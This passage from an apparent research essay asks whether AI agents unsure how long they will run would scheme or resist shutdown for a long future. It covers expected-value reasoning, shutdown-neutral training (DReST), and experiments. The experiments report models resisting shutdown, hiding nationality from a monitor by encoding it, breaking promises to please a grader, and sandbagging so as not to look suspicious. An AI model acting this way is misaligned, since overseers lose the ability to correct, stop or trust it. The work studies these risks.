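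The chance of a long episode is still 1%, and the expected gain from investing is still 93.9. The agent's choice changed only because it described the same future in more detail. If a clock recorded each episode's length to the nearest millisecond, the agent could end up ignoring even the short episodes, because each exact length would be so unlikely.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, which they call tail discounting. If the chance of getting a given payoff or anything better is below the threshold, the agent ignores that payoff except to break ties. It does the same if the chance of getting that payoff or anything worse is below the threshold. In the example, this removes only the nine longest lengths. The expected gain drops from 93.9 to about 93.8, and the agent still invests.

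An agent can apply the same idea to survival probabilities by treating a step as unreachable if the chance of getting there is below the threshold. This gives the agent a maximum horizon. Under the heavy-tailed prior from earlier, the chance of reaching step h is 1/h^1.1. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the agent ignores everything after about step 35,000. The ignored steps account for a third of its expected reward, but investing is still worthwhile. With a threshold of 1%, the agent ignores everything after about step 65 and keeps earning instead of investing.

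Tail discounting has its own strange results near the threshold. A prize with a probability just below the threshold is never better than one with a probability just above it, however much larger the less likely prize is. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the agent would invest for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a million-step episode but not for a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of a trillion-step one. And at 1.1 in 100,000 the agent is still reckless, since it will give up any sure reward for a large enough prize. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold rules out all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

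### When the objection starts to bite

Russell gives an everyday example of a sacrifice for an unlikely benefit. Kayla has a slight cough, probably from an allergy. She skips her mother's birthday party because there is a small chance that she has COVID-19 and would infect her grandfather. Her sacrifice will probably turn out to be pointless, but few people would call her a fanatic.

Investing at a 1% chance of a long episode is the same kind of decision. The agent risks 6 to gain 9,984, and a 1% chance is slightly higher than the chance of tossing seven heads in a row. Even if the agent ignored chances below 1 in 1,000, it would still invest. Wilkinson cites studies in which people treated a 1% chance as if it were zero, and he calls this clearly foolish.

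The objection becomes more serious as the long branch becomes less likely. For investing to be worthwhile, the branch must then be longer:

| Probability of the long branch | Length at which investing breaks even | Duration at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 610 steps | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,010 steps | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 600,000 steps | 1 week |
| 1 in a million | about 6 million steps | 10 weeks |
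| 1 in a billion | about 6 billion steps | 190 years |
| 1 in 10^21 | about 6 × 10^21 steps | 190 trillion years |

At probabilities down to about 1 in 100,000, the long branch lasts no longer than someone might run a program, and an agent could have evidence about how often such long runs happen. At one in a million, a threshold of the size Beckstead and Thomas use as an illustration would rule out the investment. At one in a billion, the agent would need to take seriously a single episode lasting longer than computers have existed, and the error in its probability estimate could easily exceed the probability itself. The devil's last ticket has odds like those in the bottom row. At such odds, it is fair to call the horizon argument a form of Pascal's mugging, but the argument doesn't need probabilities that small.

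### What an agent ought to do and what it will do

People worried about scheming need to know whether a trained AI system will be fanatical, which is a different question from whether a rational agent ought to be. A system might act on a one-in-a-billion chance of a long future, or ignore a 1% chance, even if philosophers proved that doing so was a mistake.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that doubt alone can make a rational agent reckless. They consider an agent that is unsure which theory of value is right and handles this uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, as it would if it were unsure about the weather. Each theory it takes seriously also ranks gambles by expected utility. If every theory ranks A at least as high as B, the agent doesn't prefer B, and if at least one of them also ranks A higher, the agent prefers A.

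A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one theory has no ceiling on utility, the sum has no ceiling either, so you have to be reckless if you give any credence to a reckless theory.

Suppose an agent is 99% confident in the utility function with a ceiling and k = 10, and 1% confident that reward adds up. Assume the two theories agree about the value of the first small amount of reward. The agent turns down the standing investment, but would accept it if the long branch lasted more than about 30,000 steps. If its confidence that reward adds up is only one in a million, the threshold rises to about 300 million steps. Greater confidence in the ceiling therefore raises the threshold for the fanatical choice but doesn't prevent it.

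Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, likewise finds that the problem of fanaticism carries over if moral uncertainty is treated like ordinary uncertainty. One way to avoid this is to act on whichever theory you find most likely and ignore the rest, but this sometimes means going against the theories even when they don't disagree. Another is to deny that there are any rules about how to act when you are unsure of the right values. Beckstead and Thomas think their result may be a reason to prefer such approaches.

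These arguments would affect a trained system only if it noticed inconsistencies in its own choices and tried to remove them. Training doesn't require consistency about tiny probabilities. It rewards habits that earn more over the episodes that actually occur. If 1% of a million training episodes run long, the system goes through about 10,000 long episodes, and investing will earn more on average. If the probability of a long episode is one in a billion, the chance that even one occurs in the million is only about 0.1%. Usually none does, and training discourages investing. Training therefore discounts such small probabilities even though no one chose a threshold.

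That protection works better for habits than for reasoning. A system that has learned to calculate expected values can apply the calculation to a probability it has never encountered, and a prompt can supply both the tiny probability and the enormous prize. A system that has picked up its attitudes to risk from human writing might instead ignore small chances. In one of the studies Wilkinson cites, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. An agent with that habit would also turn down the standing investment, giving up an expected gain of 93.9.

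## Goals that give the length of the episode no weight

The agent that invests wants as much total reward as possible from its episode, however long the episode lasts. Lower probabilities for long episodes, a ceiling on utility and a refusal to bet on long shots are all meant to limit what it will do to get that total, but they don't change the goal. If its goal instead gives no extra weight to long episodes, a small chance of one should have much less influence on what it does now.

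### Counting a fixed number of steps

Suppose the agent counts only the next ten steps. Earning then brings it 10 and investing brings it 4, whether the episode is short or long. It would keep earning even if it were certain that the episode would last a million steps.

If the agent counts the first N steps instead of the first ten, the break-even probability of the long branch is 6/(N − 10), the same as if the long branch ended at step N. When N is 16 or below, no probability is high enough to make the investment worthwhile. With a 1% chance of a long episode, the agent turns down the investment as long as N is below 610.

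Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent built this way. Machine learning gives it a model of how the world responds to its actions, and a separate planner uses the model to find the best course over the next N steps. The agent takes the first action, then plans again. It never plans more than N steps ahead, even if it runs forever. Holtman sees several safety benefits. The agent won't start building capabilities that would help only after N steps, which makes its actions easier to oversee. Mistakes in how its reward function values the far future do no immediate harm. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short planning horizon.

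In this design, the designers set the agent's horizon as a number, so they don't have to rely on short-sighted training to produce a short-sighted agent. A large neural network trained on rewards has no such setting.

A moving window also changes when an agent misbehaves. The expected-value maximizer that could cheat once for an extra 6, and get nothing afterwards, stayed honest at step 10 because of a 1% chance of a long episode. An agent with a ten-step window can gain at most 15 by staying honest at step 10, with 9 from nine more steps of reward and 6 from cheating later. A 1% chance of gaining 15 is worth 0.15 in expectation, which is less than 6, so the agent cheats at step 10. Developers who ran only short episodes would see the cheating and could correct it.

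The agent in the running example invests, even though its goal of caring about "this episode, however long" sounds almost as short-sighted as caring only about the next ten steps. If every training episode lasts ten steps, training doesn't favor either goal. Developers who want the fixed limit could run some longer episodes and credit each action only with the reward from the next ten steps. An agent that invested would then get less credit than one that kept earning.

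An agent might care about even fewer than ten steps and seek only the return on a single action, the score that training uses to decide how strongly to reinforce that action. Its choice depends on how training calculates that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards too, so with no discounting the agent again compares 203.8 for investing with 109.9 for earning, and it invests even though it cares about only one action. If the score includes only the immediate reward, as in MONA, the agent compares 0 for investing with 1 for earning and keeps earning.

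A short limit also stops an agent from doing useful work whose benefits come after the limit. For example, a coding assistant that counts only the next ten steps has no reason to spend its first hour reading the code. An overseer's score, like the one in MONA, can make up for this. If the overseer gave the agent 7 for investing, the agent with a ten-step limit would get 11 by investing and 10 by not investing, so it would invest.

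### Average reward per step

An agent might care about its average reward per step instead of its total reward. Earning gives an average of 1 in both branches. Investing gives 0.4 in the short branch and about 2 in the long one, so it loses 0.6 with probability 0.99 and gains about 1 with probability 0.01. The expected change is about −0.58, so the agent keeps earning. A longer future barely affects this, because investing can never raise the average by more than 1. For investing to break even, the long branch would need a probability of about 37.5%, whether it lasts ten thousand steps or ten billion.

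The agent's choice depends on which average it learns to maximize. Suppose developers measure performance by dividing the total reward from 100 episodes by the total number of steps. With 99 short episodes and one long one, investing yields 20,380 over 10,990 steps, or 1.85 per step, compared with 1 for earning. The long episode again determines the result because it contains 91% of the steps. The agent turns down the investment only if it learns to maximize the average of each episode's reward per step, which counts a ten-step episode as much as a 10,000-step one.

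An agent that maximizes its average reward can also care when its episode ends. An agent that has invested and reached step 10 has an average of 0.4, which every further step will raise. It would give up nearly 16,000 units of later reward for a guarantee of reaching step 10,000. An agent that earned 10 at its first step and 1 at every step since would rather stop, because its average falls as it continues. It might misbehave so that someone switches it off.

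### No preference between different lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference about when people shut them down. He calls a possible "life" of an agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. His condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
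2. The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it picks at random between them. An agent that satisfies POST always takes a reward of 10 over a reward of 4 when both come in a ten-step episode. But it picks at random between a ten-step episode with a reward of 10 and a 10,000-step episode with a reward of 19,984. It would still pick at random if the reward for the long episode were a million or zero.

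The agent has no preference between the short episode and a long one that yields 10,000, or between the short episode and a long one that yields 19,984, but it prefers the second long episode to the first. No single utility function can describe these choices, because it would have to give all three episodes the same utility. In Thornley's ice cream comparison, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with the chips to mint without them. Preferences like these are called incomplete.

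Thornley wants agents to have incomplete preferences because, with complete preferences, an agent indifferent between a short life and a long one would prefer to keep running if the long one improved even slightly. One worry is that a trader could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off, which would give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

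Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between lengths would not resist shutdown half the time. A competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, he says, so its real options are gambles over the same lengths with different probabilities. For these gambles he derives a condition called Neutrality, under which the agent never gives up anything to shift probability from one length to another. More exactly, if one option is at least as good as another at every possible length and better at some length, a neutral agent takes it, whatever the options do to the chances of each length. Thornley compares this to an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

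In one of Thornley's examples, an agent wants to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and then has a 10% chance of running for another step and making 2 more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of running for the extra step. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 paperclips against 1.2. But allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at each length: 1 against 0 if the agent stops early, and 3 against 2 if it runs for the extra step. A neutral agent therefore allows shutdown.

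In the running example, an expected-value maximizer that keeps earning would give up 1 to raise the chance of a long episode from 1% to 2%, because the change is worth 99.9. A length-neutral agent wouldn't, because it would be 1 worse off whether the episode lasted ten steps or 10,000.

An agent might take its own survival as a sign of its power. Suppose it expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and survives, because surviving would show that it was strong. Resisting is then better at the longer length, and Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after using very few resources to resist would be an even stronger sign of power. Such an agent would therefore use very few resources to resist and would be unlikely to succeed.

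Neutrality also removes one reason for scheming. Suppose the developers of the earlier agent, which can cheat for an extra 6, shut it down whenever they notice the cheating. At every possible length, an agent that cheats at the first step has 6 more than one that never cheats. A neutral agent therefore cheats at once, where developers can catch it. A reply to *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post on training such agents, makes a similar point about agents that create helpers. A neutral agent won't use extra resources to create them secretly, so people will probably notice.

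The protection works only if developers punish cheating by shutting the agent down. If they keep it running but withhold its reward, cheating reduces its reward at most episode lengths, and it again has a reason to hide.

### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that settle on one best action, so training an agent to choose at random between lengths takes an unusual reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed one called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent collects coins in a small grid world that ends after a few moves, unless it steps on a button that delays the end. It plays the same world many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, the reward for a coin worth c is

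λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its present length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest total the agent could collect at its present length.

Suppose the agent can choose between two lengths, λ is 0.9, and it chose the short one in each of the first nine rounds. In round ten, a coin brings 62% of its usual reward if the agent chooses the short length again and 161% if it switches. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate on purpose. It does best by choosing each length with probability one half and then collecting as many coins as that length allows. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy has this form.

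Their first agents stored what they learned in a lookup table. In one world, play ended after four moves, or after eight if the agent pressed the button. Agents trained with ordinary rewards almost always pressed it and took a coin worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and a coin worth 2 when they didn't. They took about as long as the ordinary agents to learn to collect coins.

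Developers of a more capable agent may not know m, the best possible score at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore removed the division by m in another world and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. The agents still mixed the two lengths to a fair degree for coin values from 0.1 to 10.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar worlds. They trained neural networks on 976 grid worlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 worlds whose designs did not appear in training. They repeated each training run with five random seeds.

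The usefulness score is the number of coins an agent collected, divided by the most it could have collected in the episode length it chose. The neutrality score is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75 for neutrality.

| Training | Usefulness on new worlds | Neutrality on new worlds |
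|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful. They suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from memorizing its training worlds, because the ordinary agents did better on those worlds and worse on the new ones. The scoring may also contribute to the difference, since DReST agents choose the short length more often and a short game may be easier to play perfectly.

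The same team later trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long tasks. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a test in which the models could influence when they would be shut down by accepting a lower score at every episode length. In each of the 500 questions, doing so raised the expected score, so an expected-value maximizer would accept the trade and a neutral agent wouldn't. The models had been trained only on choices between guaranteed outcomes, not gambles.

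| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Before training, paying was each model's most likely answer to more than half the questions. After training, that share fell below 1%. This is encouraging, because training on one kind of choice changed another kind in the predicted direction. But a neutral agent would never pay, and these models still gave paying a probability of about a quarter. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better at every length, which suggests that it partly learned to leave shutdown alone. The questions also had no real consequences for the models.

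### What a neutral agent does with the investment

A length-neutral agent won't give up anything to make its episode longer, but the investment doesn't change the episode's length. Investing is worse if the episode is short and better if it is long, so Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent invests.

Thornley gives a similar case, in which the agent can add $1 to its user's bank account now or invest, which adds nothing now and $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. He wants the agent to invest. He doesn't want neutral agents to be useless at long projects, so he derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under this condition, the agent adds up how well each option does at each possible episode length, ignoring how probable each length is, and picks the option with the higher total. Here, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 and investing scores 0 + 3, so the agent invests.

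In the running example, the result depends on how the agent measures its performance at each length:

| What the agent compares | Keep earning | Invest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, weighted by probability | 109.9 | 203.8 | Invests |
| Average reward per step, weighted by probability | 1.00 | 0.42 | Keeps earning |
| Total reward, with equal weight on both lengths | 5,005 | 9,994 | Invests |
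| Share of the best possible total, with equal weight on both lengths | 0.75 | 0.70 | Keeps earning |

The horizon argument applies more strongly to an agent that adds up the raw totals for each episode length with equal weights than to an expected-value maximizer. The expected-value maximizer invests only if the chance of a long episode is at least 0.06%, but this agent invests if the chance is anything above zero, even one in a trillion. Thornley argues that a competent agent gives every length some chance. If the agent gives equal weight to every length from 1 step up to some maximum, it invests once the maximum reaches 27 steps, however sure it is that the episode will end at step 10.

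Developers can choose other weights. Thornley's method trains the agent to be indifferent between two even gambles, one offering a dollar if the episode is short and the other offering a dollar if it is long. This makes a dollar count equally at both lengths, and changing the amounts changes the weights. Cullen and colleagues describe the agent as taking the probabilities of the lengths as fixed, though not necessarily equal. If developers set the weights to match the real chances of 99% and 1%, the agent again compares 109.9 with 203.8 and invests. To make it keep earning, they would have to make a unit of reward in the long episode worth less than 1/1,664 of a unit in the short one.

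The last row of the table uses the scaling from DReST training, which divides each total by the best possible total at that length. Earning scores 1 in the short episode and about 0.5 in the long one, while investing scores 0.4 in the short episode and 1 in the long one. Earning wins narrowly on average. Making the long episode longer doesn't change the result, but a better investment can. If investing paid 3 per step instead of 2, it would win by 0.80 to 0.67. With this scaling the agent ignores how much longer the long episode is, but it still gives that episode half the weight even when it is very unlikely.

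Whether a length-neutral agent would scheme therefore depends on what it gets by scheming. It gains nothing by looking honest just so that developers keep it running. But suppose developers give valuable access only to systems that have behaved well for eight steps, and the agent could misuse that access for the rest of a long episode. An agent that gives equal weight to raw totals will then behave well to get the access, just as it would make any other investment.

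### The price in lost performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents perform worse. He compares them to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent trained with DReST does as well as it can at each episode length but ignores that it could make the episode longer. If the coins it can reach only by pressing the button are valuable enough, an agent that presses the button only half the time can lose an arbitrarily large amount.

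Thornley answers a similar charge with a different case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car's windshield. You would rather have kept the $10 whether or not the windshield ends up smashed, but you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. He says refusing is a mistake because you prefer paying and having an intact windshield to keeping the $10 and having a smashed one. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't making that mistake.

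This shows that the agent is consistent with its own preferences, but its developers still lose the coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They say that rewarding agents for the total number of coins would teach them to prefer longer lives, which might lead them to resist shutdown. They expect neutral agents to be useful in the ordinary sense too, and plan to test this.

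The loss should be smaller outside grid worlds than Thorstad's example suggests. An agent that is unsure how long it will run can work normally and refuse only to make sacrifices for extra time, instead of picking a length at random. In the running example, an agent that refuses to give up 1 for a 2% chance of a long episode misses out on an expected 98.9. But developers who want a longer run can usually provide one, since they decide when the agent stops.

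Thorstad argues more broadly that accepting this drawback may be unnecessary, because an agent can want to keep running and still stop when asked. For example, his dog may want to eat something it has picked up, but it drops it when told to. Thornley agrees that developers should try to train agents that do what people want and dislike resisting shutdown. He proposes neutrality as a backup in case that training fails, and expects it to be easier to train because it doesn't require an agent to learn complicated human preferences.

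## What is known about trained systems

We chose the goals and beliefs of the agents in the running example, but nobody directly chooses those of a trained system. The horizon argument therefore applies to a trained system only if training happens to make it want reward over its whole episode, take a small chance of a long episode seriously, and give up reward now because of that chance.

### What training can and can't remove

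If every training episode lasts ten steps, training pushes an agent away from investing, because investing scores 4 and not investing scores 10. An agent that can't tell training from deployment can't avoid this pressure by investing only in deployment, since the same habit would show up in training.

An agent that can tell training from deployment avoids this pressure. It earns a reward of 10 in every training episode and invests only once it is deployed. This is a form of training-gaming, which means working out what the training process rewards and aiming for that.

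Training can fail to remove an agent that is holding out for a long future, even if the agent never recognizes that it is in training, when patience happens to earn high reward. Suppose an agent can cheat once for an extra 6, but developers catch the cheating in training and score the episode at zero. An agent that wants to be honest scores 10, and so does an agent that is holding out for a long episode. The second agent may spend a moment working out what the graders want, but it loses almost no reward by doing so, which leaves training almost nothing to act on. Short training episodes are therefore good at removing agents that give up reward during training for the sake of a long future, but bad at removing agents that can wait for one without losing reward.

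Developers also train systems on longer episodes, and Carlsmith imagines episodes that last a month. Training on month-long episodes punishes a model for ignoring what happens within the month, but it puts no more direct pressure on the model to care about the year five trillion than training on five-minute episodes does.

He still thinks longer episodes make such far-reaching goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, so if it later acquires a goal that extends beyond the episode, it already has the skills it needs. He also suspects that a model taught to care about a month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future, but he calls this intuition very hazy and doesn't know how to justify it.

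Companies also have a commercial reason to want systems that look past their training episodes. A company that wants a model to maximize next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long episodes, but it can rate each short piece of work by how much it seems likely to help profit in the long run. If this succeeds, the developers have deliberately created a goal that outlasts the episode, even if the model is certain when the episode ends. Carlsmith argues that if the ratings are accurate, a model gains little by gaming them, just as an employee with a perceptive supervisor does best by doing the job. But he also notes that the ratings are guesses. A plan that makes the company successful in three years may get the same rating as one that does so while causing a lot of harm, so training could instill the wrong long-term goal without anyone noticing.

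### Changing how far ahead an agent plans

The grid-world camera experiment tested one-step training on very simple agents. Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, using two-step episodes. They were looking for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses a plan that needs at least two steps to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

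In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With one-step training and an overseer's approval, the model earned less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. The comparison was repeated with ten random seeds for each method.

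The other experiment used loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan would perform. A monitor checked the model's notes for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its notes by writing it in code, then use it in the final decision, but the one-step method didn't.

These results support the idea that the horizon used in training changes what a language model learns to do, but they are weak evidence about whether a model would give up reward now for more later. Trivial tests earned as much reward as thorough ones at the first step, so the model lost nothing by setting up its later gain, and training doesn't discourage plans like that. The episodes always lasted two steps, so their length was never uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues also found that multi-step hacking can return under one-step training if the overseer's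 approval depends on how things actually turned out, because approval of the earlier step then reflects the later reward.

The agents in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* have to stay in business to keep earning. One example is an AI assistant whose user has a limited store of patience. A satisfied user adds 10 to the store and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one 100. If the store runs out, the user leaves. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral, or choose between two kinds of answer:

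- A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and dissatisfies them otherwise, for an average of 7.
- An extremely detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

With a store of 10 and one round left, the assistant prefers the extreme answer. It can't lose more than the 10 it has, so the extreme answer is worth 9 to it and the moderate one 8. The user, who bears the whole loss, would be better off with the moderate answer.

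Having more rounds left can reverse the choice. With the store at 30, the same calculation scores the extreme answer higher when two rounds are left (15.1 against 14.7) and the moderate answer higher when four are left (28.6 against 28.2). The moderate answer can't end the conversation from there, and with four rounds left the assistant has more to lose if the conversation ends. This is a small, harmless example of the horizon effect, but it applies to ideal planners that know how many rounds they could have. A trained model may not plan like this.

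### Do trained models pursue reward?

The agent in the running example wants reward for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests how far language models do too. The researchers further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to change what each believed about its grader. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each in line with its supposed grader, the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks earns reward.

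They used documents because a capable model may not believe a strange claim in its prompt, or may see the claim as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

The method was applied to two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In the test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader against users or company leaders more often as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed little.

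Another experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Ordinary copies shifted their behaviour towards the supposed grader by 33 percentage points on average, and copies trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care about what its grader rewards. The strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the late version of o3 isn't the one OpenAI released after safety training. More important for the horizon argument, the method measures whether a model follows its grader, not how far ahead it looks. A model that seeks a good mark for its current answer and one that seeks the highest total over a whole deployment would both break the promise. Højmark and colleagues also point out that the method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that is scheming.

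One case from Anthropic comes closer to patience. A Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then gave up some score by submitting a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But an agent that cared only about this one task might do the same, since a suspicious answer could be thrown out. One can't tell from a single transcript whether the model had a longer future in mind.

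### Do they try to keep running?

An agent unsure when its episode ends has a strong reason to avoid being switched off, so shutdown experiments seem a natural place to look for this behavior. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

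Clearer instructions reduced shutdown resistance a lot. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered it to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if this interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67%. An instruction that shutdown took priority over all other instructions lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

Thorstad reports that Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models how to comply with the shutdown instruction, by carrying on and asking for the next task, and resistance to shutdown disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent that resisted because it valued a long future should have resisted more after hearing this. Confusion between the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown explains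 the results better.

Thorstad adds that the study covers only one task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and that the results for most of the thirteen models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations. They took records of AI agents working on programming and computer tasks, inserted a request to stop into each, and asked a model what it would do next. The model could check a signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

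Models failed to comply with stop requests in 0.8% of tests on a set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of tasks in a computer terminal, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The small open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the terminal tasks. Without the signature check, non-compliance on those tasks rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Some of this is proper caution, since a stop request with no clear source might be an attack.

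Biyani and colleagues also had another model sort the reasons the agents gave for not complying. Common reasons were that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first, and that the work was nearly done. None of the named categories was about the agent's own future. This is weak evidence that the agents weren't considering their future, because more than half of the non-compliant responses on the coding tasks included no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

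One of the six stop requests told the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and was therefore near its end. In the tests without a signature check, this request produced the most non-compliance, 20.6% on the coding tasks and 31.1% on the terminal tasks. Kimi K3 took it as a reason to hurry and apply its fix before the budget ran out. The model expected to stop soon and kept going to finish its work, which is ordinary short-term behaviour.

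The timing of resistance alone also doesn't show how long a model expects its episode to last. On the coding tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for the earliest requests to 1.2% for the latest. On the terminal tasks, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. An agent that expects a fixed length should resist most at the start, when it has the most to lose. An agent with a heavy-tailed prior over episode length expects more remaining time the longer the episode has lasted, so it should resist more later on.

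### Games that may end at any moment

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which language models and simple programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas of uncertain length. After each round, the game ended with a fixed probability, which the prompt stated. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0.

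The choice resembles the button choice. If your opponent cooperates until you defect and then defects forever, defecting gains you 2 now and loses you 2 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore better if you expect more than one further round, which is true when the chance of ending after each round is below 50%.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected further rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
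|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 3 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the calculation recommends, and nearly all of its sampled explanations in the 75% tournament mentioned the likely ending. The OpenAI model kept cooperating even when the game was very likely to end. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance of ending but chose to cooperate to build trust in case the game went on. Both models are now old, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with a mix of opponents that changed as successful players multiplied. Still, the results show that a stated chance of ending can greatly change one model's behaviour and have no such effect on another's.

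GPT-4o mini's behaviour makes other results harder to interpret. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports games that always lasted 15 rounds, although the prompt gave only the current round number. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. Players might cooperate this much because they think the game may go on for a long time, or because they are simply inclined to cooperate, as GPT-4o mini was when it had almost nothing to gain from future rounds.

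*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to addressing what a model does when it isn't told how long a game will last. Its agents, based on Gemini Pro, competed over bids or production levels. Agents told to consider only the present round settled into selfish play, while agents told to maximize their total over a known number of rounds changed their moves slowly and cautiously. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-sighted and long-term play. An expected-value maximizer would instead settle on the play that did best on average. But Yao and colleagues mention the switching only in passing, show no data for it, and say that the behaviour depends heavily on the model.

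In *SODE* (2026), prompts that encouraged long-term thinking made Qwen models cooperate more and for longer. The effect on Llama models was weaker and less consistent.

Other experiments change the length of a whole task, and their results depend mostly on the models' ability. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) raised the number of rounds in a group task from 10 to 30. Completed tasks rose from 77 to 262 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 15 to 80 for o3, which seems to have needed the extra rounds to recover from early confusion. *CEO-Bench* (2026) had agents run a simulated company for 50 days instead of the usual 500 and told them to maximize cash over that time. Every model still ended with less than it started with. A model that fails to invest in this setting may just be bad at business, so a test of the horizon argument needs a choice whose arithmetic the model can easily do.

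### How models weigh time and risk

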